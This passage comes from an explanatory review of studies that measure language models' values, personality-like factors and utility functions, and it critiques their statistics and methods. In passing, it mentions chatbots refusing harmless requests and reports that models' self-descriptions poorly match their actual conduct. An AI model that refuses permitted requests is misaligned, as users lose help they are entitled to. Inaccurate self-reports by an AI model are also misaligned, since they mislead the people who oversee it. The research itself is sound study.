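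Song and colleagues ranked the ten values for each model by this method and by two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire. The average rank correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.74, but the reply probabilities correlated at only 0.31 with the 40-item version and 0.28 with the 21-item version. The gap was as clear for the Big Five, with a correlation of 0.77 between two questionnaires but only 0.26 and 0.11 between the questionnaires and the probabilities. Agreement with the 40-item version varied considerably across models, from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to slightly negative for Qwen 3 30B. In all eight models, power scored higher and hedonism lower in the probabilities than on the 40-item questionnaire.

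The consistency within each value disappeared too. On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variance in a model's item scores on average, compared with 23% for randomly shuffled labels. For the reply probabilities, the value labels explained about 4%, no better than shuffled labels. Noisy tags can't be the whole reason, because the same labels weakly predicted human ratings. When the researchers scored the replies by the ratings of people whose answers they hadn't used to assign the tags, the labels explained 8.4% of the variance, against 2.3% by chance.

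Song and colleagues think that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and answer every item on that subject alike. They showed the models each item with a definition of a value and asked whether the item measures that value. The average accuracy score, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.7 for the value questionnaires and 0.09 for the realistic replies. They then reworded the questionnaires to hide the subject, for example by changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

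On the personality test, the rewording halved the share of variance that the traits explained, from 49% to 24%. On the value questionnaire, the share fell only from 53% to 43%, and it fell in just five of the eight models, which could be chance. But the rewording didn't hide the values well, since the models' recognition score dropped only from 0.70 to 0.63. Recognition therefore remains a plausible explanation for the value results, and this test was too mild to confirm it or rule it out.

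Post-training appears to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and post-trained models, the share of variance explained by an item's value rose from 42% to 61% on the original wording but stayed at 45% on the reworded items. This difference appeared in all four pairs, although four pairs are too few to rule out chance. Post-training also changed the reply probabilities in much the same direction in every pair, but those changes didn't match the changes on the questionnaire.

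Role-play gave a similar result. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as a man or a woman, a young or an old person, someone on the left or the right, and someone with or without a university education. They compared the resulting shifts in the ten values with real differences between these groups in the European Social Survey. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of shifts have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for the reply probabilities. Even on the questionnaire, the shifts were more than three times as large as the real differences. Han and colleagues found similar exaggeration in GPT-4o, whose portrayals of left and right differed by 0.74 points in hedonism, compared with 0.03 among people. The human-like circle in Rozen and colleagues' study also came from role-play, so it too may appear only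 in questionnaires, but nobody has repeated the Value Anchor experiment with reply probabilities.

The probability a model gives a reply depends on the reply's length, vocabulary and topic as well as the values it expresses, so a model may give a low probability to advice that it would have phrased differently. Dividing by the number of tokens to adjust for length changed some of the correlations, but the gap between the methods remained. The replies were written by GPT-4o rather than the tested models, but they weren't far-fetched. When the researchers ranked the five replies with ten that the tested model had just written, the most likely of the five usually came about fourth out of fifteen. The results are good evidence that questionnaires don't predict which replies a model favours, but weaker evidence that its replies follow no values at all, because differences in style could hide a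 modest preference.

### Ranking 140 statements

A ranking, like a forced choice, keeps respondents from putting everything at the top. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, gave people and models the same 140 moral statements to arrange in nine columns, from −4 for the lowest priority to +4 for the highest. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with 8 in each end column and 28 in the middle one. People placed the statements by hand, while models listed all 140 in order and a program filled the columns from the list.

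This procedure, the *Q-sort*, has its own form of factor analysis, which correlates respondents instead of items. When several people rank the statements in a similar way, their shared ranking forms a factor. The 35 participants, living in 22 countries, produced three factors, which the researchers named Empathic Protection (the main view of 22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). The factors barely changed when the researchers left out any one participant, but another set of people or statements could give different ones.

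Zheng and colleagues ran 12 models ten times at each of two temperatures. For each model and temperature, they extracted three principal components from the ten rankings and compared the statements' positions on them with their positions on the three human factors. After the best possible rotation, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.37. A second measure, which compares the distances between statements, ranged from −0.04 to 0.18. In five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the rankings varied too little to yield three components. Two of the Qwen models gave the same ranking every time.

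The comparison behind these figures is uneven, so low scores don't necessarily mean that a model fails to match people. The human factors describe how groups of people rank the statements, while a model's components normally describe how its ten rankings deviate from their own average. Those deviations are mostly random variation from run to run. A model that always ranked the statements almost exactly as the Empathic Protection group does could therefore still score near zero.

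The same paper also reports a simpler and more informative check, the correlation between each model's average ranking and the human factor it resembled most. The median was 0.14 and the highest value was 0.33, so the models' priorities don't closely match any of the three human views. Rozen and colleagues found correlations of over 0.8, but they compared 19 broad values, each averaged over three items and hundreds of runs, which smooths out most disagreement about particular statements.

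Some of the mismatch may also come from unreliable rankings, since rankings that change greatly when the instructions are reworded can't consistently match anyone else's, whatever the model's values are. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its old and new average rankings was only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

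## Factors derived from models' own words and behaviour

A questionnaire written for people can reveal only the differences its items cover. Schwartz's items don't cover refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers to simple answers, though chatbots differ in both. Some researchers have therefore stopped using human scales and derive factors from what models write and do. Four such studies found three, five, five and six factors. The similarity of these small numbers would be evidence about models if the factors themselves matched, or if each study could easily have found many more.

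### Collecting the material

Much of this work borrows the *lexical hypothesis* from personality psychology, which holds that people coin words for the differences between individuals that matter most to them. If so, a researcher can find the main dimensions by collecting such words and checking which ones apply to the same individuals. ValueLex, in 2024, was the first attempt to do this for the values of language models. It elicited value words from many models and reduced them to three factors: Competence, Character and Integrity.

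*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* argues that this vocabulary has gaps and is open to response bias, and that nobody had tested whether the three factors were reliable or useful. The paper proposes a rival system, but the missing tests still matter.

The rival system starts from texts that models had written. One language model picks out short statements that express a value, and a second names that value. When two names mean nearly the same thing, the researchers keep the more frequent one. A third model then reads a respondent's free-text answers and scores how far they support each value, so respondents don't rate themselves. In earlier tests, three annotators all approved 91% of the values that the naming model produced, and the scoring model matched psychologists' judgements about 90% of the time.

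Each of 33 models answered under 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values, giving 693 combinations of model and prompt. Principal component analysis gave five factors: Social Responsibility, Risk-Taking, Rule-Following, Self-Competence and Rationality. The researchers had removed some values to get clear loadings.

Contreras asked models about their conduct instead. He used the research literature to list twelve tendencies that vary between chatbots, such as flattering agreement, needless refusal and unrequested detail. He wrote twenty statements for each tendency and worded about half of them in reverse. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, all available in early 2026, rated each statement from 1 to 5 in a fresh conversation.

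Zhao and colleagues used public records of *agents* (models working through tasks with software tools) instead of asking models questions. They gathered 345,667 records and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled the behaviour in every step as planning, reasoning, executing or one of seven other kinds. The labels yielded 211 features, such as how often a model plans and what it tends to do next. Another 107 features came from a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and positive emotion.

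A model's behaviour also depends on the task and on the *harness*, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. For each feature, the researchers therefore fitted the equation

y = μ + α + β + γ + e

where y is the value in one record, μ is a constant, α is the effect of the task, β the effect of the harness, γ the effect of the model and e the remaining variation. They then subtracted the estimates of α and β. Including γ matters because some harnesses run mostly one model, and without it the equation would credit that model's habits to the harness.

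To count as a trait, a feature had to pass three tests. First, the researchers split each model's records on a task into random halves and required the averages of the two halves to correlate at 0.7 or more, after correcting for the smaller samples. Of the 318 features, 179 passed. Second, models' scores on one kind of task had to correlate with their scores on others, at 0.3 or more on average, which left 118. The third test removed features on which models barely differed, leaving 79. This standard is demanding because it excludes any habit that a model shows only in programming.

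### How the studies arrived at their numbers

| Study | Respondents | Material | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLex | Many models | Value words that the models supplied | Competence, Character, Integrity |
| *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach* | 33 models under 21 prompts each | Free-text answers, scored for values | Social Responsibility, Risk-Taking, Rule-Following, Self-Competence, Rationality |
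| Contreras | 25 models | Ratings of 240 statements, 100 of them kept | Responsiveness, Deference, Guardedness, Boldness, Verbosity |
| Zhao and colleagues | 80 models | 318 features of task records, 79 of them kept | Planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic, absolutist |

Only the first two systems in the table are about values in the usual sense. The others describe styles of working and talking, though a few of Contreras's statements come close to values, such as one about whether a model would rather refuse a harmless request than fulfil a harmful one.

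Of the solutions that Contreras compared, the one with five factors fitted best when each item could belong to only one factor. He tried none with fewer than five, so the comparison could not show whether three or four would fit better. Together, the five factors explain 31.2% of the variance in the 240 statements, with individual factors ranging from 8.0% for Responsiveness to 4.9% for Verbosity. Some of the remaining variance is noise, but the models' scores hardly changed between runs, so a good part of it probably consists of lasting differences that show up in only one or two statements and that the five factors leave out.

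The scales look excellent on the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha is between 0.930 and 0.974, and scores from the first 15 runs correlate at 0.965 or more with scores from the other 15. But the overall fit is poor. Contreras preregistered a target of above 0.90 for the *comparative fit index*, which measures how much better a factor model reproduces the correlations than a model that assumes there are none. A perfect fit scores 1. The index was 0.53 when each of the 100 items could load only on its assigned factor, and 0.65 when items could load on several.

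The index rose to 0.81 with only the six best items per factor, and to 0.86 with the four best (20 items in total). The index tends to fall when each factor has many items, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the dropped items contradict the five factors. Still, anyone who saw only the 20-item version would think that five factors describe the models' answers much better than they do.

Zhao and colleagues used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors, running it separately on the two kinds of features. They kept two factors for the 31 features of action, which explain 78% of the variance, and four for the 48 features of language, which explain 71%.

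- **Planful** models say what they will do next at almost every step.
- **Deliberate** models analyse what they have just observed before they act.
- **Talkative** models write full sentences instead of terse notes.
- **Responsible** models write as if working alongside the reader.
- **Energetic** models narrate their own checking in the first person, with exclamations such as "Great".
- **Absolutist** models use many negations and words such as "never" and "all".

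These shares of variance are much higher than Contreras's 31.2%, but the features overlap by definition. Twenty of the 31 action features measure planning or reasoning, for example as a share of all behaviour, as a share of behaviour in each third of the record, or as the chance that it follows some other behaviour. A model that plans more often will score higher on almost all the planning features, so the feature list nearly guarantees one factor for planning and one for reasoning. The language features also overlap, because they include separate measures of all pronouns, personal pronouns, "I", "we" and "you".

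The action factors are at least stable. When the researchers reran the analysis twelve times, leaving out one kind of task each time, they always found the same two factors, with a congruence of 0.97 or more. The language factors were less stable. Six of the reruns gave four factors, and the others gave three, five or six. The absolutist factor fell to a congruence of 0.61 without the programming tasks and had no counterpart in the rerun without dialogue.

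Some of the six factors also correlate with each other, so they are not six independent dimensions. Rotation keeps the factors within each family uncorrelated, but a factor of action can still correlate with a factor of language. In the paper's scores for 78 models, deliberate and talkative correlate at about 0.6, and planful and responsible at about −0.5. Six older models, including GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3, account for roughly two-thirds of the first correlation. A joint analysis of all 79 features might well keep fewer than six factors.

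The action factors also depend on labels from GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed only weakly with a person who labelled 56 steps by hand. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B labelled 22 of the steps as planning, and the person labelled 11. The planful factor may therefore partly measure a way of writing that GPT-OSS-120B labels as planning. The language factors don't have this problem, because they come from counts made with a fixed dictionary.

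The main difficulty with the psycho-lexical study is its prompts. If every model followed them in the same way, only 21 of the 693 rows would be distinct, and the largest components would describe differences between prompts, much like the circle that Rozen and colleagues obtained from role-play. The scores for two values may also correlate only because the scoring model treats those values as similar.

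The researchers report that their five factors beat Schwartz's values in three comparisons. One of them checks how well each system fits new value measurements, where a system derived from measurements of the same kind has an obvious advantage. Another steers a model towards values inferred from people's preferences between replies. The remaining comparison uses an outside standard, the models' scores on a safety benchmark. A weighted sum of model i's values gives a number sᵢ, and the probability that model i is safer than model j is

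exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Choosing the weights that best predict safety shows how much information the values contain about it. This is a fair test of usefulness, but it provides little evidence about the number of dimensions, because five scores can predict safety well even if the models differ in thirty ways.

### Statements that all run in one direction

If a scale measures a trait, its reversed statements should load on the same factor as the ordinary ones, with the opposite sign. But each factor that Contreras found contains statements scored in only one direction. According to his scoring key, agreeing with any of the 45 statements on Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity raises the score, while agreeing with any of the 55 on Responsiveness and Deference lowers it.

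Opposite statements therefore ended up on different factors. The statement about closing with an offer of further help belongs to Verbosity, while the one about closing without such an offer belongs to Responsiveness. Some nearly contradictory statements count in the same direction on a single factor. A model scores higher on Boldness if it agrees that it states things plainly without qualifications, and also if it agrees that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. It scores lower on Responsiveness if it agrees that it follows instructions exactly, and also if it agrees that it treats them as only a starting point.

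The profile of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, shows this effect. It has the lowest Responsiveness score and the highest Verbosity score of the 25 models. But its raw ratings averaged 4.5 out of 5 for the Responsiveness statements and 4.4 for the Verbosity statements, even though several of the Responsiveness statements describe keeping answers short.

The habit of answering high or low that Meyer and colleagues measured would be expected to produce this pattern. A general tendency to agree would lower Responsiveness and Deference together and raise the other three factors. The three strongest correlations between the factor scores have the signs this predicts: −0.64 between Deference and Guardedness, −0.63 between Responsiveness and Boldness, and 0.43 between Responsiveness and Deference. But the other seven pairs correlate at 0.28 or less in either direction, so one general habit can't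 account for everything. Models may differ in how readily they accept several kinds of statement, which would also produce several factors that each run one way.

The clearest case is Deference, on which all 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98. Contreras interprets this as every model rejecting a deferential description of itself. Because agreement lowers the score, it also means that every model gave an average rating above 4 to 26 statements that mostly describe good behaviour, such as re-examining the evidence when a user objects. Contreras acknowledges that a habit of agreeing may inflate the consistency of his scales and advises treating Boldness and Verbosity as one-directional. The scoring key suggests the same caution for the other three scales.

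### Self-description and behaviour

Contreras tested whether the scores predict behaviour by sending each model 20 ordinary requests, five times each, for a total of 2,500 replies. In one request, the user is about to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on one statement per factor, for example whether the AI held back from fully engaging. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all the replies except those from its own developer's models. The table gives the correlations between the scores and the ratings across the 25 models.

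| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Human raters and AI judges largely agree about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly match either group's judgments. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 describes itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but the human raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

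Noisy ratings can't explain this. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, their correlation can be at most √(r₁r₂), and dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling corrects for the noise. The ceiling for Guardedness is about 0.78, so the corrected correlation is still only −0.18. For Verbosity, the correction raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71, which would be a fairly good match, but with 25 models the uncorrected correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported Verbosity also correlates at only 0.12 with the number of words a model writes.

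Contreras concludes that vocabulary borrowed from human psychology can't explain the gap, since he wrote his statements for chatbots. That seems right, but his scales are one-directional, so a score may mainly reflect which statements a model tends to accept, and such a score wouldn't predict conduct in any vocabulary. Some ratings also cover something different from the scale they are meant to check. People judged Deference by whether the model deferred to the user, whereas the scale includes statements about headings and encouraging language.

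This reading is supported by a second test, in which Contreras described 60 situations and asked the models to choose among four possible replies. The situations covered the same twelve tendencies as the statements, but the two sets of scores were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Since both tests measure self-report, the models' self-reports are inconsistent even without a comparison to behaviour.

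The 0.53 for Responsiveness also calls for caution, because a researcher who checked self-reports only against AI judges would have thought that scale valid. If a single trait explained the correlations among self-reports, AI ratings and human ratings, and each measure rose with it, self-reports and human ratings would correlate at no less than the product of the other two correlations, about 0.32, but they correlate at 0.18. The shortfall could be chance in a sample of 25, but it would make sense if models share a notion of what a helpful assistant sounds like that differs somewhat from people's. The AI judges also rely more on length than people do. Their ratings of Verbosity correlate at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

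Zhao and colleagues looked for the same gap using records from actual tasks. They correlated their six factors with the models' self-ratings on the Big Five personality traits and found an average strength of 0.11. They put the usual figure for people at around 0.30. Extraversion should rise with the energetic factor, and agreeableness with the responsible factor, but the correlations were 0.07 and −0.20. Part of the shortfall may arise because the traits and factors don't match closely. For example, a model that writes "Great, I can see the file" isn't obviously extraverted. But the two studies both found a weak link between self-report and conduct while using different statements and different measures of behaviour, which makes it the best-supported finding in this line of work.

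### Whether the factors match

Most of the factors with similar names across the four solutions have items that measure different things. The similarly named pairs are Competence and Self-Competence, Risk-Taking and Boldness, Rule-Following and Deference, Social Responsibility and the responsible factor, and Verbosity and the talkative factor. A model scores high on the responsible factor by writing "we", "you" and "please", which has little to do with concern for society. The talkative factor measures whether a model writes full sentences, regardless of length, whereas Verbosity is about caveats, introductions and offers of more help. Boldness mostly concerns unusual phrasing and expressing a point of view. One Deference statement is about following established conventions, and agreeing with it lowers the Deference score, when it should raise the score if Deference matched Rule-Following.

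Competence and Self-Competence are the most plausible pair, since both come from value words. But they aren't independent findings, because the psycho-lexical study took part of its text from the ValueLex data.

A proper test would measure the same models with two instruments and correlate the scores. Nobody has published such a test for these factors, but ten models appear in both Contreras's score tables and those of Zhao and colleagues. Across those ten, self-reported Verbosity and the talkative factor correlate at about 0.2. With so few models, the true correlation could be anything from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, so this result neither supports a match nor rules one out.

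So far, the studies have only a small number of factors in common, and each could have reached a different number with other reasonable choices. Contreras would have reported 19 factors if he had kept to parallel analysis, the rule he registered. Zhao and colleagues would probably have reported fewer than six if they had analysed all their features together. Contreras also discarded items that load on several factors, which makes any solution look simpler than the full set of answers.

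The factors found also depend on which models are sampled. In the agent records, newer models tend to score lower on the responsible factor (correlation with release date −0.68) and the energetic factor (−0.53). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, score far above every other model on the responsible factor. Much of what these two factors capture is therefore a change in style between model generations, and they might not appear in a sample of models from a single year. Planfulness rises with release date (0.42) and is the only factor that correlates with task success (0.38). Much of this rise may come from developers training agents to finish long tasks.

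## Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Factor analysis compares different models, so it can't show whether any single model's choices are consistent with one another. To find out, researchers have to collect thousands of choices from one model and check whether a single ranking of outcomes accounts for them. Mazeika and colleagues did this for 23 models in February 2025 and published a fuller version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

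They call complete and transitive preferences coherent. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the model prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. If both conditions hold, we can sort the outcomes from worst to best and assign each one its position as its utility. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Even one cycle makes such an assignment impossible, because no numbers satisfy U(x) > U(y) > U(z) > U(x).

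A utility function assigns one number to each outcome, but that number can depend on many features, just as the price of a house depends on its size, location and condition. A good fit therefore doesn't mean that a model has few within-model dimensions. Choices that depend on only two features can also fail to fit. Suppose someone picks the rescue plan that saves more lives, unless the difference is five lives or fewer, in which case they pick the cheaper plan. Plan x saves 100 people for $3 million, y saves 95 for $2 million, and z saves 90 for $1 million. This person prefers y to x and z to y because they cost less, but prefers x to z because it saves ten more lives. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can match all three.

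### Collecting the choices

The 500 outcomes include gifts ("You receive a horse"), chores such as spending six hours helping an author edit a novel, and news about economics, science or the legal status of AI. The model compares each pair 20 times at a temperature of 1.0, 10 times in each order. If 16 of the 20 answers favour one outcome, the recorded preference is 0.8. With so few answers, the standard error is about 0.09.

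Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers from every model. Mazeika and colleagues ask about only 8,965 pairs, or 7%. They get this number of pairs from the formula 2N log₂N, where N is the number of outcomes. If a model's choices were perfectly consistent, sorting the list would take at most about half as many comparisons, so the rest allow for noise.

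The researchers choose most of the pairs based on the model's earlier answers. The first 500 pairs are random, except that every outcome appears in exactly two of them. After fitting rough utilities to these answers, the researchers look for untested pairs whose estimated utilities are close together (in the lowest 10% of differences) and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far (in the lowest 20%). They draw up to 500 such pairs at random, put them to the model, fit the utilities again and repeat. If too few pairs qualify, they loosen the limits and then fill the rest of the batch with random pairs.

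This saves questions because some answers are predictable. Once a rough fit puts an asteroid strike far below a fall in global poverty, asking the model to choose between them adds little information. Mazeika and colleagues report that the method gives more accurate utilities than asking about the same number of random pairs.

### The Thurstonian model

A model's answers are rarely unanimous, so the fit has to predict how often it picks each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues use a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). At each choice, the chooser draws a utility for both outcomes and takes the higher one. If the draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of choosing x is the probability that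 this difference is positive:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive values.

Take three outcomes with means of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.3, each with a variance of 0.5. The two variances in any pair add up to 1, so the denominator is 1 and only the difference in means matters:

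| Choice | Difference in means | Predicted probability | Expected wins in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 0.8 | 0.79 | 16 |
| y over z | 0.5 | 0.69 | 14 |
| x over z | 1.3 | 0.90 | 18 |

To fit the utilities, the researchers adjust the means and variances until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones. If the model had picked z over x in 18 of the 20 answers, no means and variances could match all three pairs, because means that put x above y and y above z also put x above z.

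The variances allow for outcomes that a model ranks less reliably, perhaps because their descriptions are vague. If z had a variance of 4.5 instead of 0.5, the model would choose x over z only 72% of the time, less often than it chooses x over y, even though z would still have the lowest mean.

Only relative utilities matter in this statistical model. Adding 10 to every mean doesn't change the predicted choices, and neither does doubling all the means and standard deviations. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a negative utility doesn't mean that the language model would rather avoid the outcome.

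The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of 2026 models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It uses a simpler formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity one strength, s, with no variance, and predicts that x beats y with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y))). Each language model answers every pair once in each order, after giving a brief reason. If its pick changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. This kind of fit produces a ranking even if the choices contain many cycles, so a ranking isn't evidence of coherence unless the fit is also tested on how well it predicts choices.

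### Results across 23 models

For that test, Mazeika and colleagues use randomly chosen pairs that were not used in the fitting, rather than seeking out pairs where the preference is close. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of these pairs in which the model, as predicted, chooses the outcome with the higher mean utility in a majority of its answers.

They also report two simpler measures. Average confidence is the share of answers for the more popular outcome in each pair. The cycle rate is the probability that three outcomes drawn from the tested pairs form a cycle. The NeurIPS version compares all three measures with those of a program that answers A or B by flipping a coin. The table's last column gives the correlation with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, across the 18 open and 5 proprietary models.

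| Measure | Coin flips | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
| Cycle rate | 33% | 2.5% | −0.79 (for its logarithm) |

More capable models are more decisive, produce fewer cycles and make choices that a utility function predicts better. The method doesn't find order in pure noise. When the utility function was fitted to coin flips, it could match part of that data because it had 1,000 means and variances to adjust, but it predicted new flips no better than chance.

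The paper gives the cycle rates as base-10 logarithms, −0.484 for coin flips and −1.61 for GPT-4o, which convert to the percentages in the table (about 33% and 2.5%). Coin flips should produce cycles only 25% of the time, because the preferences within three pairs can combine in eight ways and two of these are cycles. The paper's baseline may be higher because of ties, since 20 coin flips split evenly 18% of the time. The paper also states that the rate falls below 1% for the largest models, but this can't be true of all the leading models, because GPT-4o was one of the most capable models tested.

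High confidence alone is weak evidence of coherence. A program could pick a random winner for each pair of outcomes and always give that answer. Its confidence would be 100%, but about a quarter of its triples would be cycles. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisive preferences could be "merely random arrangements" and rely on the other two measures to rule this out. Forced choice also hides one kind of incompleteness, because a model that cannot compare two outcomes must still choose one.

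A low cycle rate and high accuracy show that a model's choices aren't arbitrary, but not what they are based on. A program that always picked the longer description would have no cycles and perfect accuracy, apart from ties. A utility function would fit its choices, but the utilities would have nothing to do with values. Excluding this kind of explanation requires looking at the ranking. The models' rankings generally favour good news over bad, and are clearly not based on length.

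Pairs of outcomes that a model values almost equally lower the accuracy even if its preferences are coherent, so an accuracy of 92% does not mean that 8% of GPT-4o's preferences are incoherent. Suppose a perfectly coherent model slightly favours one outcome and picks it 55% of the time. In about a quarter of 20-answer samples, most of the answers would favour the other outcome.

The trend with capability may reflect how well models handle the questions rather than the growth of a value system. A small model may misread "a national carbon tax" or fail to compare it with a horse, and its answers will then be noisy whatever it values. MMLU and the preference questions both require the model to answer with a letter, so a model that is bad at matching letters to options will do badly on both. The 23 models are also not independent pieces of evidence, because they come from a few families, including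 four versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

### Asteroids and kayaks

The list contains both "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation" and "You receive a kayak". Any model that can tell a catastrophe from a gift will consistently prefer the kayak. Many random triples consist of outcomes this far apart, such as the asteroid, the kayak and a large fall in poverty. To rank these three without a cycle, a model only has to recognise roughly how good each one sounds.

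Suppose a chooser sorts the 500 outcomes into k levels of equal size. It always picks the outcome on the higher level, and flips a coin when both are on the same level. Two random outcomes share a level with probability of about 1/k, and a utility function mispredicts half of those choices, so its accuracy is about 1 − 1/(2k). A cycle can occur only among three outcomes on the same level. Three random outcomes share a level with probability of about 1/k², and a quarter of such triples form cycles, so the cycle rate is about 1/(4k²).

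| Levels | Held-out accuracy | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all coin flips) | 50% | 25% |
| 2 (good and bad) | 75% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 83% | 2.8% |
| 6 | 92% | 0.7% |

A chooser with only six levels would match GPT-4o's accuracy and produce even fewer cycles, despite having no preferences among the 83 or so outcomes on each level. GPT-4o's preferences are probably not arranged like this, but accuracy and cycle rates on random pairs can't distinguish a detailed ranking from a coarse one with noise inside each level.

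The results still show more than a division into good and bad, which would give only 75% accuracy. Kayaks, carbon taxes and jobs at McDonald's have no obvious common measure, so placing them consistently on even six levels requires some general standard. To find out how fine that standard is, researchers need to test outcomes that differ by small steps. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) does this and reports clear overall trends, but strict ordering averages only 59.5%.

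### Lotteries

Transitivity concerns only the order of outcomes. To test whether the distances between utilities mean anything, Mazeika and colleagues turned to lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated the utility of each lottery from the model's choices, then compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = Σ p(o) U(o)

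An agent that satisfies this equation has the *expected utility property*. In the worked example, a lottery with an equal chance of x (1.0) or z (−0.3) should have a utility of 0.35. If the utility fitted to the model's choices is 0.2 instead, the error is 0.15.

This test is more demanding than counting cycles. The Thurstonian fit infers the distances between utilities from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, and it doesn't force them to agree with how the model values lotteries, which depends on how it weighs risks. The average error correlates at −0.87 with MMLU scores. It falls from about 1.0 in the weakest models to about 0.3 in the strongest, with utilities ranging from roughly −3 to 3.

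An error of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the prizes are. In the example, a model that gave the lottery a random utility between those of its two prizes would miss by 0.33 on average. Part of the improvement could therefore come from models placing a gamble between its worst and best prizes, without weighing the probabilities correctly.

The researchers also tested uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by each one's chance of winning. Models with higher MMLU scores again had smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.68. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that models combine their preferences with their knowledge of how likely events are. But a model that reacts to the word "Democrat" would give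 the party's victory and each candidate's victory similar utilities, so it would pass the test without estimating any probabilities.

### Means and ends

People value some things, such as studying for an exam, because of what they lead to. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models' preferences using 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. In one scenario, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and he ends up either promoted or burnt out. Working hard gives him a 70% chance of promotion, compared with 20% otherwise.

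If the starting points matter only for their consequences, their values follow from the values of the endings, r:

V(works hard) = 0.7 r(promoted) + 0.3 r(burnt out)

V(doesn't) = 0.2 r(promoted) + 0.8 r(burnt out)

With values of 1 for promotion and −1 for burnout, working hard is worth 0.4 and not working is worth −0.6. The researchers choose the ending values that make these equations best fit the model's four fitted utilities. They call the remaining mismatch the *instrumentality loss*. It falls as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −0.56.

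As a control, they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made promotion less likely. The fit was then poor, and more capable models no longer did better. This shows that the equations don't fit every set of utilities. But it doesn't show that the models value hard work as a means, because a model that likes both diligence and promotion without connecting them would also fit the realistic scenario and fail the reversed one. A better test would change the consequences in the description itself and check whether the utility of working hard changes with them.

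### Open-ended questions

All of these tests use one-letter answers. To see whether the utilities also predict what a model says in its own words, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire. They checked how often the model's answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The share of answers that matched rose with MMLU scores (correlation 0.87) and exceeded 60% in the largest models. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it was 36.6%.

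If there are many options, 60% is far above chance, so the utilities aren't just a product of the two-letter format. But they fail to predict up to 40% of the answers even in these models, and for some questions familiarity could explain the successes. A model may name the museum's most famous painting, and also pick it in forced choices, because that painting appears most often in writing about the museum. The earlier finding that 105 models almost always name the oak when asked for a tree shows how strong such habits can be.

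The test also covers only what the model says it would do in hypothetical choices. Studies by Contreras and by Zhao and colleagues found a weak link between self-description and conduct, so the same utilities may not predict an agent's behaviour in a real task.

### Reading utilities from hidden states

A network processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. If the network computes something like a utility, it might be possible to read it from these numbers. Mazeika and colleagues gave models one outcome at a time and recorded the hidden states. They then trained a *linear probe*, which predicts the mean utility as a weighted sum:

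μ(o) = w₁h₁(o) + w₂h₂(o) + … + b

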